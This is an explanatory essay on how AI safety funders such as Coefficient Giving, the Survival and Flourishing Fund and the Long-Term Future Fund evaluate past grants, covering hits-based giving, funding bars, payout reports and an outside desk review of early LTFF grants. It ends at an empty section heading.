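# How AI safety funders evaluate the grants they have already made

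## What it means to evaluate a past grant, and who the funders are

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Philanthropy funds much of the work done outside the AI companies. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, began funding this work in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested, according to Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Other funds followed, and the total is now hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

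A retrospective evaluation assesses what a grant produced and whether it was worth making, once the grantee has spent the money. AI safety funders have published few of these evaluations. This matters to donors, who have little besides reputation to help them choose among funds, and to researchers, whose next grant may depend on what someone thinks of their last one.

### The life of a grant

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, once published a list of invented but representative applications to show donors what their money might fund. One is for a one-year stipend of $120,000 for a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning who wants to try a new approach to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

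An application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) goes to one fund manager, called the principal investigator, who weighs the likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gives a score from -5 to +5. Other managers may add scores. If the average clears a threshold, the fund approves the grant. Somebody must then get a grant agreement signed and wire the money, which is tedious and harder than it sounds. Manifund, a funding platform, does this work for the blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme because he found it so unpleasant the first time.

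The researcher works for a year, perhaps sending a progress report partway through. When the money runs out, they move on or apply for a further grant, called a renewal.

A funder could evaluate the grant at several points, each with its own weakness. On the day of the decision there are no results yet, but the managers can write down what they expect to happen. Without that record, any later check will rely on memory. A progress report comes early, but it is written by the grantee, who has the most reason to make the work look good. At the end of the year, the papers exist but are too new for anyone to have used them. Five years on, their influence is easier to see, but other funders have by then paid for parts of the same career, so the effect of this grant is harder to isolate.

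A funder has to form an opinion only at renewal, when an application is waiting, but that opinion concerns next year's work. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports a $68 million, three-year renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which is more than double the previous four years of support. An outsider can infer that the grantmakers think well of Epoch, but cannot tell how they graded those four years or what standard they used.

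Shorter investigations get money out sooner, but they probably also leave less of a record for anyone who later wants to compare a grant's result with what the funder expected. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from one person besides the main investigator, and the team approved an initial $10 million for a mathematics and AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation.

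### Four questions

People who ask whether a grant "worked" may mean any of four things.

One way to evaluate a past grant is to check whether the grantee did the work. For the interpretability stipend, this means finding out whether the researcher spent the year on interpretability and finished something. A progress report is usually enough to tell.

Someone competent has to read the work to judge whether it was good, and competent people disagree. The funder also can't judge the work simply by whether it liked the conclusions. Berger and Oehlsen describe two papers from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. In the other, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack from the models of the time. The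 studies looked at somewhat different conditions, and both may be good research.

Whether a grant caused an outcome is a question of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. The researcher might have found another funder, or done much the same work as an employee. Holden Karnofsky discussed this problem in his April 2016 essay *Hits-based giving*, when he and Cari Tuna signed off on Open Philanthropy's grants together. He argued that if a grant would suit another funder, either that funder was about to make it, and the grant only speeds things up a little, or that funder turned it down for a good reason.

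An evaluator can ask whether the decision to make a grant was sound, given what the funder knew at the time. The outcome is only weak evidence of this, because it also depends on luck. The evaluator needs the application, the scores, the reasons for the decision and some idea of the competing applications, all as they stood when the funder decided.

These questions often have different answers for the same grant. A researcher may write an excellent paper that two other funders would have paid for, in which case the grant made little difference. Another may fall ill in the second month of a project that deserved its grant, and finish little of it. Most confusion in this area comes from treating the answer to an easy question as the answer to a hard one, typically by taking a list of finished papers as proof that the money was well spent.

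### Hits-based giving

The fourth question is especially awkward for AI safety funders because many of them expect most of their grants to fail. In Karnofsky's standard statement of the idea, a funder who wants to do as much good as possible should care about expected value, the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability. In his example, $1 million that will certainly prevent 500 deaths and $1 million with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 are equally attractive. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if the possible success was large enough.

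He went further and argued that the best philanthropy would often be of this kind. His cases include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. A funder looking for such successes should not insist on strong evidence beforehand, since it tends to exist only where others have already put in money and effort.

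One failed grant is therefore weak evidence about the person who made it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good grantmaker picks a hit one time in ten and a mediocre one picks a hit one time in twenty, and that an observer starts out thinking a grantmaker is equally likely to be either. After one failure, the observer's estimate of the chance that the grantmaker is good falls from 50% to just under 49%. Twenty failures in a row reduce it to about 25%, while a single hit, starting again from 50%, raises it to 67%. An evaluation should therefore consider the whole portfolio and focus mainly on the hits.

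There is an obvious worry here. The same arithmetic shelters a bad grantmaker for a long time, and in AI safety, where an idea may take years to prove useful, it could shelter one indefinitely unless somebody counts. Peter Wildeford saw this within the year. In December 2016 Wildeford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to have it carried out. (He summarised the doctrine as accepting that 90% of grants have no impact at all. Karnofsky had claimed less: that he was open to grants with such odds.)

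Karnofsky thought hits-based giving still required careful choices. He wanted staff to know a field deeply, consider a project's best and worst plausible outcomes, find out what other funders thought of it, and be candid about their doubts. If the funder kept records, an evaluator can check most of this without waiting to see whether the project is a hit.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder. Its staff mostly seek out and investigate grants themselves, and its largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, so about a third went to AI safety. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

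The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its method, the S-process, works roughly as follows. For every application, each evaluator on a panel estimates how much good an additional dollar would do at each grant size. Tallinn specifies in the same format how much he wants to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, the evaluators discuss and revise their numbers, and Tallinn makes final adjustments. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

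Some SFF applicants receive a "speculation grant" before the round ends, so two judgments of the same applicant can be compared. In 2025 the Secure AI Project had $520,000 in speculation grants, and the full panel then recommended $383,000. Across the whole round, the amounts by which speculation grants exceeded the panel's recommendations totaled $0.59 million. This is evidence about how much evaluators agree, but not about the grants' results, since hardly any existed yet.

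Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give and also runs funds. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, one of these funds, for work on the most advanced AI systems, raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations in its first nine months.

Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who award grants on their own judgment. Many of them work in AI safety research. Manifund is small, and its money can reach a grantee within days of a regrantor's recommendation. It thinks Open Philanthropy and SFF are better placed to cover an established organisation's yearly budget. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists the 146 grants in its 2025 cycle with the regrantors' names. The grants range from $50 towards an experiment on reducing the need for sleep to $200,000 for Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

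| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Over $1B (its own projection) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $50M directed, including nuclear and other risks (a lower bound) | Expects growth; no figure given |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33M recommended, mostly but not only for AI | $20M to $40M (estimate) |
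| Manifund | $2M regranted, in a cycle that ran from April 2025 to June 2026 | $2M to $5M (fundraising target) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Just under $35M over its whole life, 2017 to 2026 | About $3.7M left to distribute (estimate) |

The amounts in the table are less comparable than they look. "Committed" money may be paid out over several years. About $9.7 million of SFF's $34.33 million is matching pledges, which Tallinn will pay only if other donors give too. SFF's range for 2026, which comes from the grants directory Granted AI, includes new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, and may well prove too low. The round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that every round from the second half of 2022 through 2024 exceeded the top of its estimate, and the 2025 round, estimated at $10 million to $20 million,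 did so by far more.

The rows also shouldn't be added together, because funders give to one another. Open Philanthropy at one time supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money, so both funders could report the same success if it began with an LTFF grant.

### The funding bar

A funder's bar is the lowest estimated value at which it will make a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is a useful example because its managers express their bar as a number. The average score an application needed was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. When the fund announced the 2.9 figure, it explained to donors that donations had fallen while applications had grown in number and quality. The fund also had a general policy against saving money from one year to the next, so a bad year for fundraising raised the bar more or less immediately.

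With about $5 million to spend over six months, the managers could fund every application down to a score of 2.5. With about $7.5 million, they could go down to 2.0. The difference matters for applicants such as a recent graduate of a leading university who shows some signs of commitment and ability, but nothing exceptional, and wants a stipend for independent research that the managers do not find especially compelling. Linch Zhang, one of the authors, thought the median application of this kind would have fallen just above the bar before November 2022 and a bit below it in the months that followed.

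In another invented example, a funder has already paid a computer science PhD to learn machine learning safety, "without substantial results". The PhD now asks for $85,000 to spend a year on a different, more theoretical agenda. The managers put this application in the $7.5 million tier, so the disappointing first grant did not rule out a second. The fund would probably approve the application if money was plentiful and refuse it if not. An outsider who saw only the refusal might mistake it for a judgment of the research, which is one reason to be careful about reading renewal decisions as kill criteria (conditions, stated in advance, that end a project).

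The scores are of limited use in a retrospective evaluation. The managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear the threshold, so they scored carefully only near it. They also did not try to track expected cost-effectiveness. If a grant scored +4 achieved nothing and one scored +3 did very well, that would therefore reveal little about their judgment. The threshold does matter, because whether a grant was worth making depends on what else the money could have funded at the time. A grant that looks weak beside the applications of late 2023 may have been a reasonable use of money in early 2022.

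### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2026 the LTFF's managers decided to step down and close the fund. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, according to EA Funds, the programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that housed it. The average grant was a little over $42,000.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, one of the managers, speaking only for themselves, gave the reasons for closing the fund. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund began, and now many do. The manager thought the field most needed people who could spot neglected ideas and act on them, rather than more hours of evaluation, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to become such a person because it leaves little time for research or building organisations. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable.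 Some of the grants this manager liked best, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics, were also legally complex and created risks for CEA.

These reasons don't include any assessment of what the 820 grants had produced. EA Funds calls the LTFF "highly impactful" and says it wrote the first cheque to many good organisations, but includes no evaluation to support the claim.

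About $2.8 million of the remaining balance will go to existing applicants and similar projects under the old managers' direction, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the S-process. Roughly $0.9 million will seed a successor at CEA, the Transformative AI Fund. Its head, Lowe Lundin, works full-time, whereas the LTFF had relied largely on people who spent less than half their time on grantmaking. The new fund expects to make grants mostly below $150,000, and it too expects most of them to achieve little or nothing.

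The managers handed over the money but not the old name, because they think the LTFF's record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people and that a new team should build its own. If they are right, a review of the LTFF's past grants would still be useful after the fund is gone, because some of its managers will keep making grants through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. It would help much less in judging the Transformative AI Fund. Lundin's team has promised quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026, and asks to be judged by those.

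## What funders publish about their grants

The quarterly reports that Lundin has promised are payout reports, which list the grants a fund made in a given period and sometimes give the reasons for each. Funds write them when the money goes out or soon after, so they mostly record what the managers hoped the grants would achieve. The LTFF's reports from 2019, 2021 and 2024 show how much a donor could learn from them, and how that changed as the fund grew.

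### Three LTFF reports

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150 in April 2019 and gave reasons for every one. The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote its entry, and the length of the entry depended on how much time that person had. Helen Toner's entry on a careers workshop is two sentences long, while Oliver Habryka wrote roughly a thousand words on a $28,000 grant to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to contestants at mathematics olympiads.

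Habryka broke his case for the novels into three parts: how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants are a good audience for it, and whether the team could deliver. He called the last the weakest link, since he didn't know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of the team. Anyone checking his reasoning later could start with that part.

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, received $30,000 for work that included impact measures, which are ways of limiting how much an AI system changes its surroundings. In his entry on the grant, Habryka wrote that he admired the way Turner worked but thought impact measures very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. He recommended the grant only because researchers he trusted were excited about the idea, and he asked readers not to take it as an endorsement of the research direction. So if impact measures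 turned out not to help, that would not show that he had misjudged the grant.

Other entries give an evaluator much less information. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers because he found their directions promising and learned a lot from talking to them. He said researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, would assess the quality of the work. He gave no date or criteria for that assessment, and MIRI was due to receive $50,000 in the same round. The entry on Ought, a nonprofit the fund had also supported in its previous round, mostly repeats the earlier reasons and leaves out what the first grant achieved.

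The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's managers, tended to name his main concern about each grant. With a grant of up to $200,000 for David Krueger's new AI safety lab at Cambridge, he worried that the unrestricted money might pay for a student the fund would not have chosen. He thought the grant "barely" cleared the bar on its short-term effects alone. He also made a testable estimate that students who trained in a safety-focused lab would save six months to a year of catching up after they graduated.

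The managers published some of their scores in 2021. Four of the six gave the highest possible score to an application from John Wentworth, an independent researcher, who received $35,000. Readers rarely see such scores, which would let them check years later whether the grants the managers rated highest did better than the rest.

One of the 2021 grants was a $41,869 renewal for an anonymous doctoral student at Oxford whom the fund had first supported in August 2019. The money was for things like a cleaning service and home office equipment, to free up time for research. Gleave reasoned from a general estimate that an extra $20,000 a year might buy two to eight more productive hours a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very excited to buy a typical junior safety researcher's time at $50 an hour, but would lean against it at $200. The best way to narrow the estimate would be to find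 out how many hours the first grant had actually bought.

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh et al., 2024), apparently the fund's last payout report, covers 141 grants worth $5.36 million. It discusses six, which together received about 6% of the money, and Zhang and colleagues warn that these are probably unrepresentative. It refers readers to a list for the other public grants.

Two of the six write-ups have a line headed "Outcomes". Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent computing power for a study of whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. He and his co-authors published the paper, which found that the models do not do so by default. The other grant was $40,000 to turn blog posts on steering language models into academic publications. Two preprints had come out, but as far as Zhang knew, no journal or conference had formally published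 either. The second outcome is particularly informative because readers can compare it with the grant's purpose and see that the work was only partly done.

The main text contains the fullest assessments. Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos, had received $39,000 in 2019 and now received $121,575. Zhang wrote that the fund had been consistently happy with Miles's progress and that a typical video drew 100,000 to 200,000 views. He thought Miles's other projects had probably achieved less than the videos, and noted that Miles had gone about a year without releasing a video.

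Logan Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years. His team published work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for picking out interpretable features inside a language model, around the same time as the AI company Anthropic published similar research. Zhang counted this kind of work among the most meaningful advances of 2023. When he circulated a draft, a senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because only that paper had enough evidence to be worth building on. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the expertise to settle it. He published the objection, so his readers know about the dispute, though they are not much better able to settle it than he was.

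These are retrospective evaluations, if brief ones. They come from the fund itself, though, and cover grants that it chose to discuss.

### When the regular reports stopped

In 2019 and 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund made grants in three rounds a year. Its published explanations of those grants varied in detail. For one round, it published only short explanations because its managers had run out of time, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, planned to follow up with longer ones.

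The Long-Term Future Fund stopped reporting regularly after the report for December 2021. By then it had switched to accepting applications all year. Its chair stopped requiring detailed write-ups, and the fund relied on a public database instead. Its next payout report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023) covered the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023, and Zhang and colleagues covered the following eleven months. The fund tried returning to fixed rounds in early 2025, partly in the hope of giving donors clearer feedback on the impact of their contributions, but it does not seem to have published a report on that round before it closed.

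According to the 2023 report, the higher bar that the managers adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year, if their scores were consistent over time. This calculation uses the scores from when the managers made each decision, so it doesn't reflect how the grants turned out.

EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025, including those of its animal welfare, global health and infrastructure funds. Anyone can download the list or filter it by fund, date, grantee and amount, but it has no filter for how a grant turned out.

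### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy also used to publish some of its doubts. Berger recalls that when it hired Lewis Bollard to lead its farm animal welfare grants in 2015, it wrote publicly about its worry that he might not have enough experience. It now credits his team's grants with improving the lives of billions of animals, and readers can compare that claim with the original worry.

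Open Philanthropy's more recent public entries on AI grants can be very short. Its grants list gives only a title, an organisation, a focus area, an amount and a date for a $3.6 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends. Some grants also have a description. Open Philanthropy recommended $7.8 million to EA Funds to support regranting by the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund. The description of that grant, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's automatically compiled page *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*, is three sentences long and covers the amount, the recipients and a broad aim. It includes neither the funder's reservations nor any account of what the two funds had done with earlier money.

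The database has also become less complete. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy warned that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work and might be withdrawn. It generally leaves out grants that staff advise for donors other than Good Ventures, partly because Open Philanthropy does not want to take undue credit for those donors' giving. These donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million, or roughly a fifth, in 2025.

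The yearly progress posts do report results, as highlights. The review of 2024 mentions about $25 million spent on tests of what AI agents can do, some of which the US and UK governments and two leading AI companies were already using. It also mentions press praise for Epoch AI and an awards shortlisting for BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses. The programme updates name AI grantees only for things that went well. A government's use of a test is evidence that the work was useful to someone, whereas a place on a shortlist is evidence of a good reputation.

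In his letter on 2025, Berger writes that he had struggled for years to state the organisation's track record concisely, until staff compiled a short summary of its biggest wins when it changed its name. According to the summary, its global health work saved more than 100,000 lives and its animal welfare work improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals. The AI entry has no such number. It claims that Open Philanthropy "jumpstarted the field" and supported people who went on to do important work.

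Berger's main example in AI is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, where he discloses that his wife works. Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when what became MATS was a side project of some people at Stanford. The first group under the MATS name had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several groups a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The growth is impressive, but the 80% is the programme's own figure. MATS also admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, and people who can get through that selection might well have entered the field without the programme.

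Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives a fuller account, fund by fund, of results in global health, farm animal welfare and several other areas. Its examples include a diagnostics company that has sold about 3 million tests for sickle cell disease and a price negotiation that cut the cost of a tuberculosis treatment from $400 to $310. For AI, Berger's letter links to a separate programme update.

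A list like the global health one would be harder to write for AI safety, which has no natural unit like a test sold or a price cut. The global health post is a selection of good news, and some of its largest numbers, such as 30,000 children's lives saved through early diagnosis, are the grantees' own estimates. But readers could check the price of the tuberculosis drug themselves.

### The reports that stay private

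Funders know more about results than they publish. LTFF grantees, for example, sign an agreement that states the grant's purpose, the records they must keep and when the fund may take its money back. They then send a progress report every six months. Fund managers use these reports to judge any later application from the same person.

The reports can also change a manager's mind about a whole category of grants. The fund's chair explained in 2024 that he had lost interest in speculative advocacy projects partly because, according to the progress reports, they rarely succeeded. He added that the fund had supported few of them. Other funders would have liked to know about these results, but he mentioned them only while answering criticism of a single grant.

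That grant, made in July 2022, provided $100,000 to develop and market a video game explaining why it is hard to build an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, an outsider looked for the game and found no sign of it. The manager who had handled the application then said publicly that the grant was bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again, both because of the missing output and because money had been unusually plentiful in 2022. The chair believed that the developer had put in the promised hours. Together these comments make a good short evaluation, which exists because an outsider asked about the grant.

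A grantee who never applies again probably gets less scrutiny, although some of the worst failures are likely to be in that group.

In 2023 the managers said they had done some lightweight internal checks of upskilling grants, which pay people to learn a field. They thought these grants were often useful and hoped to share data within months. They were also trying to arrange evaluations by outside groups, but the chair later said he was unhappy with the work the fund had commissioned. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers record predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve, but its grants list doesn't include these predictions.

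Longview Philanthropy sends its private fund reports directly to donors instead of publishing them, which allows it to use those funds for confidential or riskier projects. Donors to these funds may therefore know much more about the grants than researchers or rival funders do.

### Why funders publish so little

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have mostly blamed a lack of time for publishing less detail about their grants. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while most managers worked on the fund for only a few hours a week. The chair at the time ended the detailed reports to protect grantmaking, which she thought did more good than informing the public. Zhang published his longer write-ups after he joined EA Funds full-time.

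Some grants are also confidential. In the period to April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the LTFF to leave them out of its public reports. In the following eleven months, 13 asked for no public report and another 25 asked for anonymity. The managers say that only a small minority of confidential grants involve research that would be dangerous to publicise. Some early-career applicants don't want to be publicly associated with effective altruism, the movement that much of this money comes from. Zhang sympathises with them, but he suspects that others ask for anonymity because they find a public funding source a nuisance, and he has become slightly less willing to make anonymous grants.

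Confidentiality can hide good results as well as bad ones. Zhang thought a $17,000 grant to an anonymous researcher might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant that year, or at least in the top three, but outsiders can't check this.

Funders also have to consider fairness to the grantee. Many LTFF grants went to one named person, often early in their career, who could be harmed by a published verdict of failure. In 2021 the fund showed its payout reports to grantees before publishing them, and said it sympathised with people who were uncomfortable with a detailed write-up. This is considerate, but it also makes the fund less likely to publish a harsh assessment.

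These are decent reasons not to publish a file on every grantee, but much weaker reasons not to publish overall results. A fund could sort its finished grants into a few grades and publish how many fell into each, without naming anyone. This would take some staff time, but less than writing hundreds of individual write-ups.

### The Animal Welfare Fund's approach

The managers of the Animal Welfare Fund, another part of EA Funds, lean towards sharing an overall success rate or describing the grants that account for most of the impact. They have said that publishing individual failures could make grantees less candid and lead readers to draw overly broad conclusions about a method or an organisation.

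A donor would learn different things from the two options. Under hits-based giving, a fund with a 10% success rate may be excellent, and one with an 80% success rate may be choosing projects that are too safe. A success rate would therefore mean little without information on how large the successes were. The fund would also be judging its own grants, so the rate would depend on what it counted as a success.

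According to the Animal Welfare Fund's report on the second half of 2025, applicants now submit measurable objectives, and the fund's managers decide what would count as success or failure while evaluating an application. One $137,000 grant supports a British charity that campaigns for crabs, lobsters and prawns. One of the charity's aims, which anyone could check, is to bring at least ten organisations into an international coalition during the grant period.

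Published results still lag behind the system, and the same report contains no success rate. In the Animal Welfare Fund's *October to December 2024*, the managers explain that they leave outcome data out of initial payout reports because the grants are so recent. That is reasonable, but it means someone has to check the outcomes later. In an earlier Animal Welfare Fund report, the "Outcomes" line for a cage-free campaign in Ghana begins with a note that the grant is still running. In EA Funds' *Animal Welfare Fund*, a profile of a shrimp welfare project lists laboratory tests, work with several farms in India and a webinar, all within months of the grant. These show that the grantee had started work, but not yet that the project had improved the welfare of any shrimp.

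An AI safety fund could copy the method by asking an interpretability researcher to promise two papers and then counting them, but the count would show only that the researcher did the work. The Transformative AI Fund has not explained how it will address this limitation. EA Funds has promised that the new fund's reports will include "impact assessment" among aggregate figures that also cover confidential grants.

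### What an outsider can work out

An outsider can establish who paid whom, how much and when, at least for the larger public grants, but this takes patience and care. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), for example, charts spending by cause and year, and acknowledges that its figures for long-term risks come only from Open Philanthropy's grants and so omit those of SFF and EA Funds.

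Outsiders can also follow a few grantees through the LTFF's reports. Turner received another $30,000 in 2021 for work on a closely related problem, despite Habryka's doubts about the direction. Tegan McCaslin, who studies AI forecasting and strategy, received $30,000 in 2019 and $80,401 in 2021. The larger second grant suggests approval but, as with Epoch AI's renewal, doesn't show the reasons for it. For Miles there is also a written assessment, which leaves less guesswork.

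Outsiders have a harder time judging whether a decision was sound. Habryka and Gleave's long write-ups give the reasons for a grant and the doubts about it at the time, but for most of the 141 grants in the 2024 report, the public can see at most a one-line database entry.

The published grant records don't include rejected applicants. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund approved 159 of 825 applications. If outsiders knew who submitted the other 666, they could find out how many did the proposed work without the grant, which would be some of the best available evidence on counterfactual impact. The fund has good reasons to keep those names private, but it could check this itself and publish only the totals.

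Outsiders cannot estimate how often the grants succeeded, because the public record consists mostly of successes and grants with no published result. A grant with no published result may have failed, or no manager may have had time to write it up.

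## Outside reviews of what grants produced

An outsider can still try to find out how a fund's grants turned out by looking up every grantee. The researcher Nuño Sempere did this in 2021 for two of the LTFF's early rounds, November 2018 and April 2019, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. By then the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, who wanted to see more evaluations of effective altruism projects, had suggested the review.

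### How Sempere graded the grants

This was a desk review, an evaluation made from public information with little or no contact with the grantees. For each grant, Sempere searched Google and two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people in this field post much of their work. He then judged whether the grant had achieved the purpose stated in the fund's write-up, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed. He did not have the grant applications. He followed up on a few grants but did not contact every grantee, because he was aiming for 80% of the value in 20% of the time.

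| Outcome | Funding | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 (22%) | 6 (26%) |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 (18%) | 5 (22%) |
| Not as successful as hoped for | $80,000 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Not successful | $110,000 (14%) | 3 (13%) |
| Very little information | $287,900 (36%) | 6 (26%) |
| Total | $803,650 | 23 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. That was proper, but it removed almost a fifth of the money from the review. AI safety was a small field, so anyone who knew it well enough to judge the work probably knew some of the grantees.

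Sempere described the result as a success rate of 30% to 40%, but in his table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. Those 11 grants received 41% of the money, which is closer to his range.

### The grants with little information

The success rate depends heavily on what one assumes about the six grants that left little trace.

| Assumption about the six | Success rate by grants | Success rate by money |
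|---|---|---|
| All of them failed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Leave them out | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All of them succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |

If the five excluded grants could also have gone either way, the range widens to between 39% and 79%.

Leaving the six out amounts to assuming that they succeeded as often as the others. That is probably too generous, because people who abandon a project are less likely to tell anyone than people who finish one. Counting them all as failures would be too harsh. Sempere was inclined to do so until he followed up on some of the grants with no visible results and found work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to follow. If a quick search misses one success in five, the 11 visible successes imply about 14 in all, a success rate of 60%. This is only a guess, and emailing the six grantees might have settled the matter.

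The six grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest, so the review is weakest on some of the fund's largest grants.

Sempere (2021) estimated in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* that his LTFF review had two significant errors and about half a dozen minor ones across 24 grants, one more than the table shows. If both significant errors were failures counted as successes, the true number of successes would be 9 instead of 11, or 39% of the 23 grants in the table. If both were successes counted as failures, it would be 13, or 57%. He also found significant errors in at least three of the ten verdicts in his review of prize-winning forum posts. Other reviewers who work at that speed probably make errors at a similar rate, whether or not they publish their error rate.

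Even a complete and accurate review would be an unreliable guide to the fund's other grants. If 11 of 23 grants succeed, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 67%. The LTFF also changed a lot after 2019, as several readers told Sempere at the time.

### What "as expected" means

One reader asked whether Sempere meant the fund's expectations, his own, or those of donors in general. Sempere replied that he would have liked to measure every grant in a common unit of good done per dollar, but this was impractical, so he judged each grant on its own terms. A modest project that delivered what it promised therefore gets the same grade as an ambitious one that did the same, even if the ambitious one was a hundred times more useful.

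His second published example, a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, shows the problem. Kocherga was a community hub in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept it alive until 2020, after which it supported itself. It had moved online, where it was running 8 to 12 events a week with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere graded the grant "as successful as expected" but remarked that the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years earlier.

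Excluding the six blanks, six grants beat expectations, five met them and six fell short. Another reader took this near-symmetry as a sign that the fund's expectations had been about right. They may have been, which would be useful to know about a grantmaker. The grades are better evidence about the fund's expectations than about the quality of its grants, because a fund that made mediocre grants and expected mediocre results could produce the same pattern.

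Sempere also looked for what the successes had in common, and found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to do significantly better. He suggested that people often pursue a direction without pay at first, show that they can do it, and get paid later. It is sensible for a grantmaker to look for such experience, though a fund that required it would mostly reward people who could afford to work unpaid. In the discussion under the review, he added that grants for conferences and workshops had generally done what they set out to do, and that the research grants that went badly seemed to have had vaguer plans. He warned that he might be calling those plans vague because the research had failed.

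A collaborator who had read all the evaluations said that few were surprising, and that a regular reader of the two forums could probably have guessed most of the grades. This may mean that a quick search is accurate enough. It may also mean that the grades partly follow the grantees' reputations on those forums, since Sempere searched there.

### The cost of a view

The clearest evaluation is of Robert Miles's $39,000 grant from 2019. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere calculated a cost of 7 cents a view, "assuming a grant a year", called this very cheap, and graded the grant more successful than expected.

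Nine videos with 107,000 views each make 963,000 views. If the single grant of $39,000 paid for all of them, each view cost 4 cents. If each year of work required a grant of that size, two years cost $78,000, or 8 cents per view, which is close to Sempere's figure. One could also count only the views above the old average, assuming Miles would have made nine videos anyway and got 20,000 views for each. That leaves 783,000 extra views, at 5 cents each for one grant or 10 cents for two.

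Miles had other income, including about $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters, so the fund can't take credit for all the views. Sempere raised this point using Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among contributors, and thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap. At that price, the $39,000 would have bought 130,000 views, or about one in seven of the videos' total.

The differences between these low figures hardly matter, because the purpose of funding AI safety videos is not to get views. Sempere himself says the important question is whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society. The $39,000 was a bargain if they persuaded even one capable person to spend a career on AI safety, but if they persuaded nobody, it makes no difference whether a view cost 4 cents or 30. In a later forum discussion, one participant knew of people who traced their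 decision to work in the field to Miles's videos. That is encouraging, but a survey of people who entered the field would be better evidence.

Miles's work is also among the easiest to evaluate, because he publishes it under his own name on a site that counts the audience. A reviewer has no similar measure for an independent researcher whose main output is a better understanding of a problem.

### Why 23 grants are too few

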